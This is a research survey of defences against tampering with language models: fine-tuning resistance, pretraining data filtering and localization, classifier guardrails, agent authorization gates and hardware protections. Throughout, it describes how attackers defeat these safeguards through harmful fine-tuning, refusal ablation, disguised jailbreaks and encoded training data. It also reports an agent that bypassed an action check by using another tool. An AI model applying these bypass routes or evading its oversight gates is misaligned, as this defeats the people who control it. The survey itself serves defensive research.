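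L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the usual loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, with a minus sign so that training makes those answers less likely. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise at each layer. If a layer's activations look like noise whatever the harmful text is, the layers above it have no information they can use to construct a harmful answer.

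Most of the resistance to later training comes from the noise term. Without it, training mainly changed the last layers, and the model mostly suppressed harmful words just before output. An attack with 10,000 examples then restored harmful behaviour almost completely.

The main experiment used Llama-2-7b-chat and BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions in 14 categories. A separate classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. Rosati and colleagues attacked the models by training them on 1,000 or 10,000 examples at each of three learning rates. The undefended model's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the defended model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. The defended model scored within 0.02 of the original on seven standard tests and learned five harmless text-generation tasks equally well. By these measurements the method, unlike TAR, met the stability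 and trainability conditions with almost no loss in performance.

They also applied the defence with the first layers (0 to 10) frozen. An attack with 1,000 examples at the lowest learning rate then raised harmfulness to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when the defence could change every layer. Freezing layers 20 to 31 instead made almost no difference. The protection therefore depended on changes to layers near the input, and changes to later layers could not make up for their absence.

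The defence's main weakness was generalization. It worked against categories of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of its training, with harmfulness scores no higher than 0.14, but those questions also came from BeaverTails. An attack with HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions, could break it. The researchers also report that attackers can succeed with higher learning rates, more data and a thorough search over settings. Harmless training may also weaken the defence. After the model had learned one of the five harmless tasks, the same small attack raised its harmfulness to 0.27.

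They support the method with a theorem relating the information in a model's activations to the probability that training will reach a harmful set of weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that removing information isn't enough to guarantee tamper resistance, and that a guarantee would also have to constrain how the attacker's training proceeds.

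### SEAM

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, makes harmful training damage the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. One step of an attack moves the weights by −η g_h, which changes the ordinary loss by approximately

−η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the attack slightly improves the model's ordinary performance, while a negative dot product means the attack makes it worse. With g_h = (2, 0), g_b = (−1, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the dot product is −2 and the ordinary loss rises by 0.2.

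SEAM trains the weights until the gradients oppose each other. Its self-destruction loss is the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The full loss is

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · cos(g_h, g_b)

L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model performed at close to chance level even before an attack. When they left out the cosine term, the model kept its abilities after being attacked.

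Minimising the cosine directly would require the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights, which is infeasible for a model with 7 billion weights. SEAM instead computes each gradient at the current weights and again at a nearby point, and uses the difference to estimate the second-derivative information it needs.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B by training it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The table gives averages over 20 runs. A classifier scored harmfulness, and ability is the average score on four standard tests. Before the attack, ability was 51.6% for the original model and 50.8% for the defended one.

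| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

At the lowest learning rate the defended model resisted the attack and stayed usable. At the two highest rates it collapsed and answered with strings of words such as "to", "the" and "a". Its harmfulness scores at those rates were near zero because its output was incoherent, not because it refused.

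Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. One of their fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2 met both conditions, reaching 11.7% harmfulness and 49.7% ability at the lowest learning rate. For that test, they built the defence from seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked with examples from the other seven. Attacks of up to 50,000 steps at very low learning rates did not compromise the model, though one of 12,500 steps came close, with 9.9% harmfulness and 39.2% ability. Another attack, which also trained on ordinary data to preserve ability, reached 9.4% harmfulness and 44.6% ability.

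Two newer models crossed both thresholds under the attack settings in the table. The defended Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with ability at 40.4% in one attack, and the defended Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% with ability at 35.5% in another. The undefended versions reached about 78% harmfulness under the same attacks. The defence also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ability more before any attack, from 61.5% to 55.2%.

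A collapsed model is hard to repair. Wang and colleagues trained one for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, and its ability rose only from 24.5% to 25.8%. But an attacker has little reason to repair it, because they can start again from the downloaded file, which is still intact. Each collapse therefore wastes one training run, and self-destruction deters an attacker only if nearly every choice of training settings leads to failure.

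The defense also works only against someone who trains on harmful examples. Wang and colleagues tried an attack that uses no gradient descent and instead edits the weights directly to remove an internal direction associated with refusals. It succeeded on 98% of requests to the defended model, compared with 99% for the undefended model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found the same weakness more generally. Well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised success rates against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

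### Mechanisms added in 2026

The 2024 results for TAR and representation noising are now mainly of historical interest because both defences soon failed in some settings under independent testing. Longer training alone can weaken several other methods. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked six other defences for 3,375 steps, all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than at release. In response, newer methods simulate stronger attackers or limit which weights the attacker can train.

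PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), makes long simulations affordable. TAR runs a new attack for every update of the original weights. PATCHER runs one long attack, stores the total displacement δ that it caused, and reuses δ for many updates. The defender minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers. The model thus learns to answer safely both as released and after the stored displacement.

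A bound on the error in the defender's gradient explains why this might work. If the simulated attack has T_train steps and the real one has T_test, and the real one is at least as long, the relative error σ satisfies

σ ≤ η ( M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train) ) + O(η²)

M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe the two loss landscapes. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. Reusing δ adds only an error of order η², which is small when the learning rate is small. But the first term grows with T_test no matter how long the simulation was, and the attacker chooses T_test after release. The bound also assumes that the developer simulates the attack with the attacker's own data.

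The attacker's training data made a large difference in the experiments. When the attacker trained on harmful BeaverTails examples, PATCHER held the attack success rate on AdvBench to 18%, compared with 56% for plain supervised fine-tuning, the next best method. The 67.5% reduction reported in the abstract comes from this comparison. When the attacker trained on Toxic-DPO instead, the rate was 71% for PATCHER and 76% for plain fine-tuning. TAR did worse than plain fine-tuning on both datasets, with rates of 91% on BeaverTails and 97% on Toxic-DPO.

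*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes releasing a model with most weights open for training but a small safety-critical part frozen, encrypted or entangled with the rest of the model. The goal is for harmful fine-tuning of the open weights to fail while that part stays in place. The threat model gives the attacker full control over how the open weights are trained but excludes deleting, bypassing, replacing or separately retraining the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. If an attacker can find a replacement that takes few resources, the defence no longer applies.

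## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The third approach is to prevent the model from learning dangerous knowledge. An attacker who removes the refusals must then teach the model the missing subject, which takes suitable texts, computing time and some skill. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, this approach is unusually durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

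Developers have to act during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. They would have to retrain existing models from scratch.

### Filtering the training data

The simplest method is to delete dangerous documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the resulting gap in the model's knowledge survives tampering. It used the biology part of WMDP as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, as the TAR experiments did.

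Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computation, so the filter works in two stages. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on WMDP's biology topics. A program searched the training data for these terms and passed about 92% of the documents without further checks, because they contained fewer than two. The rest went to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained to tell hazardous documents from ordinary biology and general text. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

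They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered data. The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had caught, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed about 5% of that phase's documents.

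It was difficult to show that the filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge, because always picking the longest of WMDP's four answers scores 46%, well above chance. The researchers therefore built two stricter tests. The first left out questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The second, a cloze test, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the choices together. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. They showed no noticeable loss of general ability.

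These models withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, which amounted to two passes over the same WMDP documents. Two runs trained every weight and two used low-rank adapters. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations on harmful text. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biothreats.

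The filtered models were vulnerable to a latent-space attack, which changes no weights. The attacker adds a disturbance to the model's internal activations while it processes the prompt, and tunes the disturbance on a few dozen questions until the model answers correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions but little knowledge of biology. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to the attack.

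Training the models on false information did not help. The researchers had another model rewrite the WMDP documents with errors and added these versions to the final phase of training. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them exploit shortcuts in the questions.

### What the attack costs

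Filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards, but the *Deep Ignorance* team doesn't consider 10,000 steps a large amount. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands, at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such attack takes about 10 hours on one H200 processor and costs $50. The forum essay on tamper resistance put the cost at about $200. The estimates may differ because the original report of 17 hours on two processors can be read as covering one attack or all four.

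Both figures exclude the cost of obtaining the right text, which could be far higher than the cost of computing. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. This barrier varies by field. For protein models, where most of the relevant data is public, Maiwald and colleagues spent about $80 to restore what filtering had removed.

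### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

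A classifier marked each medical token, using the text on both sides to tell, for example, a biological virus from a computer virus. The model was not trained to predict the marked tokens. One version, called loss masking, left them in the text the model read, and the other, called removal, replaced them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same level in medicine. With token removal, the largest model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect grew with model size.

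Token removal beat document filtering by a factor of more than 200 on the first measure, but by a factor of only about 9 on relearning. The relearning test counted the fine-tuning tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's medical performance. It compared both kinds of filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to lose a piece of knowledge by pushing its activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector. Relearning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the size of their pretraining, whichever method was used.

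### Storing the knowledge in removable weights

A filter works only as well as its labels, because every dangerous document it misses trains the whole model. In localization, the developer leaves the dangerous material in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a reserved part of the network, then deletes that part before release. The developer chooses this location in advance, whereas freezing methods require finding where training happened to put safe behaviour.

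Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with masks on the gradients. Training computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the network's connections. Let g(v) be the gradient at component v, and let u stand for each component that v feeds into. Gradient routing computes

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the developer chooses α for each training example and connection. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. Setting it to 0 on a connection stops the example from sending any learning signal back through that connection. The forward calculation doesn't change, so the model still uses all its weights to make the prediction.

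Cloud and colleagues tested a version called Expand, Route, Ablate on a small model trained on children's stories, treating stories about forests and trees as the unwanted knowledge. They added neurons to some layers and directed the learning from the unwanted stories into them. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage from the deletion. When all the unwanted stories were labeled, filtering them out of the training data made the knowledge hardest to relearn. When some were unlabeled, routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, but it made the model worse at the remaining stories.

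The proposed explanation for this advantage is an effect called absorption. Training on labelled examples builds features in the reserved neurons that also help predict similar, unlabelled examples. Because the model uses those features, it makes smaller errors on the unlabelled text, leaving less for the other weights to learn.

A larger test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters routed just 20 tokens, including "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology documents and by even more, 1.94, on general text. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two of the biology documents, the increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on general text. The removal was selective only after the repair, and retraining on two documents is a very weak attack.

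Selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refines the idea. It reserves a block of attention heads and neurons in every layer and treats each training text according to its label:

| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled dangerous | Uses all weights | Sets the gradients of the general weights to zero | Reserved block only |
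| Labelled harmless | Sets the reserved block to zero | Ordinary | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Ordinary | Both |

The mask in the backward pass keeps labelled dangerous text from changing the general weights. The mask in the forward pass trains the model to work without the block. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the block to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using biology as the knowledge to remove. The block took up one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. They then fine-tuned the model on half biology and half other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

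| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning the removed knowledge took seven times as much training after masking as after RMU. Masking matched the stricter filter while keeping more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment. Part of its early lead over filtering may be because the masked model was slightly weaker overall. Masking needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

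Its main advantage again appears when labels are missing. In a separate test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the block, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. This leakage also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

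Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language a removable module each. A provider could keep a module for trusted users and delete it from a public release without training two models. With complete labels, their method removed knowledge about as well as filtering. In a test with half the labels missing, the model with its modules deleted performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

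### Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining

A filter normally discards the documents it catches. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of them as negative examples. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the unwanted subject. They ranked the training documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until these made up 20% of all tokens. The model pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps it took one step in the opposite direction, which raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. In its simplest form, that step is

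θ ← θ + c η ∇L_removed(θ)

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting these documents. Setting c to 3 or 5, as in the main experiments, makes the step larger than an ordinary one. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

DETER's success is somewhat surprising because it never simulates an attacker, and in Henderson and colleagues' small experiment, penalising the harmful task without such a simulation gave no protection. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that DETER's two kinds of training step complement each other, because the suppression steps work against medical predictions while the ordinary pretraining steps between them support useful predictions elsewhere.

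Optimizers keep running records of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate records for the two kinds of step. When Glarou and Jaggi made them share one record, the medical loss of a model with 113 million parameters rose by 11.0 instead of 0.5, but sharing also ruined its performance on biology. Nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, so poor performance at release is weak evidence that a model will relearn slowly.

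To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The attacker used whichever learning rate and schedule worked fastest. The table shows how many million tokens of fine-tuning each model needed.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
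| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, DETER raised the number of training tokens an attacker needed by a factor of 20, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. The larger amount is only 0.010% of the pretraining tokens, or just over six pretraining batches, and the smaller is less than a third of a batch. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 2.09 million tokens require about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 40 seconds on an H100 processor at the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts of training are small and that every method they tested failed within them.

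Filtering alone resisted attack for at least 85 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment but for only 0.10 million here. The two experiments used different subjects, training data and attacks. The factor of 20 is more informative than either count, though it may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

Predicting medical papers well is also easier than answering medical questions. In a longer attack, the DETER models remained worse at the questions than the filtered models, even after catching up at predicting the papers. By the end, however, they had lost their advantage over token filtering.

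### Costs and limits

All these methods can remove harmless knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. At 1 billion parameters, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 over an unfiltered model, while document filtering alone raised it by 0.44. A labelling mistake can also do more harm with DETER, because it may train the model against a harmless document instead of just leaving the document out.

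Better labels would help only up to a point. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons. A narrow filter might therefore leave enough for a model to work out the rest, while a filter broad enough to prevent this could make the model useless for biology. They argue that localization could ease this trade-off, but Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible by any method when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily.

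A model trained without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The paper notes that anyone who can find a document for the model can also read it, so the model adds little, but this is less reassuring when the person needs help understanding or applying the document. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to be similarly vulnerable to knowledge supplied in the prompt.

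Filtering also does little about harms that need no special knowledge, such as abusive text. Two earlier studies filtered toxic and other harmful material out of pretraining data, and both found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts. *Deep Ignorance* tested fine-tuning attacks on models from one of those studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant. The paper suggests that a filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from few documents, but a model needs no such facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. It may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

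Developers therefore still need refusal training, and the type of filter affects how well that training works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without noticeably more refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which would make it hard to set different rules for two subjects that the filter had removed together.

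## Placing the safeguard where later training cannot write

A model trained on filtered data still needs to refuse some requests, and later training can easily remove refusals stored in the weights. The fourth approach puts the safeguard in a separate component to which later training has no write access. This component checks every output or action before it takes effect. The program that blocked negative outputs in the two-weight example worked this way.

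Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue for this arrangement in robots. They accept that training can make a model safer, but point out that even a well-trained model can fail in an unfamiliar situation. If its only safeguard is inside the model, nothing else in the robot will stop an unsafe movement.

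### Write access and bypass

The approach depends on two conditions. *No write access* means neither the later training nor the system it produces can change the safeguard's code, weights, settings or stored data. *No bypass* means every output or action has to pass through the safeguard first.

In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) apply both conditions to AI agents, models that act by using software tools. Many agents run in the same program as their safety checks. Those checks fail the first condition because an agent that can run code in that program may be able to overwrite them.

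Moving the checks to another machine can solve that problem but still leave a way around them. Suppose a company's agent is meant to ask an approval server before it pays an invoice. The agent can't log in to the server, so it can't change the rules. But if the agent also has the password to the bank account, it can pay without asking. The company can prevent this by giving the password only to the server.

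Dobrin and Chmiel find this gap in the Microsoft Authorization Fabric, a design from a Microsoft community blog. The fabric makes its decisions outside the agent's process, but the agent's software has to send it each request and follow its decision. Under the design's guidance, builders should leave no path around the check, but they have to enforce this themselves.

If the system keeps running when the safeguard stops responding, an attacker can also bypass the safeguard by overloading it. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore require the system to "fail closed", meaning that it refuses every action that lacks a valid approval. Overloading the safeguard then causes an outage but lets nothing harmful through.

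A safeguard can meet both conditions and still approve something harmful, so its accuracy needs separate evidence.

### Classifiers around a hosted model

The best-measured example is the set of classifiers that Anthropic built around its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a first version that used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

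Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past this design by scattering a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or by having the model answer in terms that made sense only next to the prompt. These disguises also made the model less useful. Under two of them, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between the two results concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

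Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This worked better but cost half as much again. To save computation, they added a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations. For each token t it computes

sₜ = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers, w and b are the probe's trained numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. On a model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

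The probe has to classify an answer before it is complete, although each training label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, so training the probe to flag every token in it would teach it to flag harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a refusal.

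In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. For that 5.5%, the verdict combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's.

To test the designs, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The first row of the table is their later version of the 2025 design.

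| Design | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate comes from a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Cost percentages are relative to the design in the first row. If that design cost about as much to run as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

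The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. There were only one to five successes against each of the last three designs, too few to show which is hardest to break. Paid testers may also miss strategies that experts can find. None of them found a universal strategy against the two-stage design in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

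The provider has to be trusted to keep the classifiers running and set their thresholds sensibly. Users can neither change them nor inspect them.

A customer who fine-tunes the guarded model can't change the classifiers either, but can change their inputs. The probe is the most exposed, because even with w and b fixed, training that moves the activations from ψ to ψ′ changes its score to σ(w · ψ′ + b). Lee and colleagues' probe still worked on most prompts after fine-tuning had removed the refusals, which is mildly reassuring. However, their attacks weren't aimed at the probe, and Anthropic's testers attacked with prompts rather than training. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model guarded by a probe would therefore have to retest the probe on the fine-tuned model.

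### Adapters in a fine-tuning service

A provider that offers fine-tuning can keep the original weights W₀ fixed and train a separate adapter for each customer. Only the provider's program writes to the original weights or the adapters. If an adapter turns out to be harmful, the provider can remove it, and each layer computes W₀x again. One customer's adapter also doesn't affect the model other customers use.

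These benefits follow from the design and need no experiment to confirm them, but they don't make the adapted model safe. An adapter can cancel refusals that depend on W₀, so the provider also has to check the training data, the finished model or its outputs.

Checking a customer's training data is unreliable. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, describes an attack in which the customer encodes harmful examples so that they pass the provider's moderation. Qi and colleagues' ten examples could also pass moderation because they contain no openly toxic content.

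The provider can test the finished model with harmful requests before releasing it to the customer. This should catch a model that has stopped refusing, but it can miss a backdoor if no test request contains the trigger. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that deliberately trained backdoors persist through standard safety training, so extra refusal training may not remove the backdoor. Lee and colleagues tried repairing the update directly, but this failed against an attacker who knew about the repair.

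An output classifier stays in place whatever the adapter contains, which makes it the most dependable of the three checks. But a model trained on encoded examples might also learn to encode its answers. Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when attackers used only prompts to get disguised answers. Fine-tuning could reduce that loss by training the model to answer this way.

If a provider loads a customer's malicious file on the machine that holds the safeguards, the customer may also gain write access without any training. One of the studies in the review scanned the Hugging Face model hub and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts that ran code as soon as someone loaded them.

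Overall, attacks on hosted services have been tested more realistically than defences. In the studies Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

### A separate process that authorizes actions

For an agent, the important output is often an action, such as deleting a file or sending money. Dobrin and Chmiel mention a case from the launch material for Galileo Agent Control, a competing product. An agent in production got around a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool. The check may have worked perfectly on the tool it covered.

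Their own system, developed at ARYA Labs, is a separate program that must approve each action. Requests pass through four checkpoints, including one at the web server and one where the agent calls a tool, and any of them can block the request. The agent won't start if it can't reach the authorization program. The program also logs a signed entry for every action it allows, so outsiders can detect that a compromised program has been approving forbidden actions, though only after the fact.

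The design relies on the deploying company's staff to route every action through the checkpoints and protect the key that signs the rules. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that someone who holds the key can approve a malicious policy.

The developers tested the program with 6,240 hostile authorization requests, including forged and reused approvals, and none succeeded. It also refused all 704 attempts by a self-modifying program to change its safety-critical parts. No outside team has attacked a live deployment. The developers also assumed that the attacker could not read the signing key or change the settings of the service that stores the rules. The tests are good evidence that the gate rejects bad requests, but much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could rewrite the rules or find a path around the gate.

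The system also comes with a machine-checked proof, but only for a small function that decides whether the agent's software may send a request after the authorization program has failed to respond. The function has 12 possible combinations of inputs, and the proof shows that it never allows a request it should refuse. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that evaluates the rules and verifies signatures, but did not prove it correct.

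Writing the rules may be the harder problem, especially for robots. A filter on a robot's movements can prevent collisions, but it can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous. A language model might recognise that danger but is too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore propose two gates. A decision gate checks the robot's plan and sends it back if it looks unsafe, and an action gate enforces physical limits on each motor command.

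Their paper argues for this design but doesn't test it. They note that existing movement filters need a definition of every unsafe state and an accurate model of how the robot moves, which are hard to provide in a cluttered home. They also note that decision checks that use language models can make the same kinds of mistakes as the model they supervise. Separating the safeguard from the robot's main model keeps later training from changing it, but doesn't guarantee that the two will fail in different situations.

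### Protected hardware

In the previous designs, someone with full control of the machine can turn the safeguard off. A protected execution environment is meant to limit even that person. It is a part of a processor that hides its memory from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed record of what software it has loaded.

A developer could use hardware attestation to tie a model to its safeguard by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to hardware whose attestation shows that it is running the approved model and filter together. The machine's owner could then use the model but could not extract the weights or run them without the filter. This is an argument from the design, and the measurements that Zhou and colleagues report are of speed. On Nvidia's Hopper processors, protected mode slows most language-model queries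 by less than 7%, and by almost nothing for larger models and longer texts.

The design shifts trust to the processor's manufacturer and to whoever wrote the approved software. Zhou and colleagues note that attackers have extracted secrets from protected environments through side channels, such as timing, and through flaws in how processors execute instructions ahead of time. Customers of a hosted model need the provider's cooperation to turn the protection on or check an attestation. The fifth approach, cryptographic proofs of which weights ran, is meant to avoid relying on the hardware.

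### Weights built into a chip

The startup Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights into the circuits of a chip. Its first product, the HC1, contains Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that the weights are in read-only memory set at the factory, so software can't change them. To build in a different model, Taalas changes two metal layers of the chip's design, and it says it can turn finished weights into working cards in two months.

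Bajic says in the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, that the chip supports fine-tuning through LoRA adapters. According to The Next Platform, the chip stores these adapters in a separate block of ordinary writable memory, which also holds the model's working data for each conversation.

The chip's behaviour can therefore change even though its weights are permanent. On ordinary hardware, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a much larger Llama model using only an adapter. The same attack should work on the chip unless Taalas restricts the size of adapters or who can load them.

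Taalas built the chip for speed and low cost, and Bajic doesn't present the fixed weights as a safety feature. To fit Meta's released weights on the chip, Taalas rounded them to 3 or 6 bits each, which somewhat lowered the quality of the model's answers. A developer who wanted to preserve the original model's refusals would have to retest them after the rounding.

A chip without writable adapters would meet the first condition for its weights. It would still need something to prevent bypass, because a server's owner can send requests to another processor, and anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and run it elsewhere. Mistakes would also be expensive to fix, because changing a safeguard in read-only memory would require new chips. Anthropic could redesign its classifiers after attackers found weaknesses in them.

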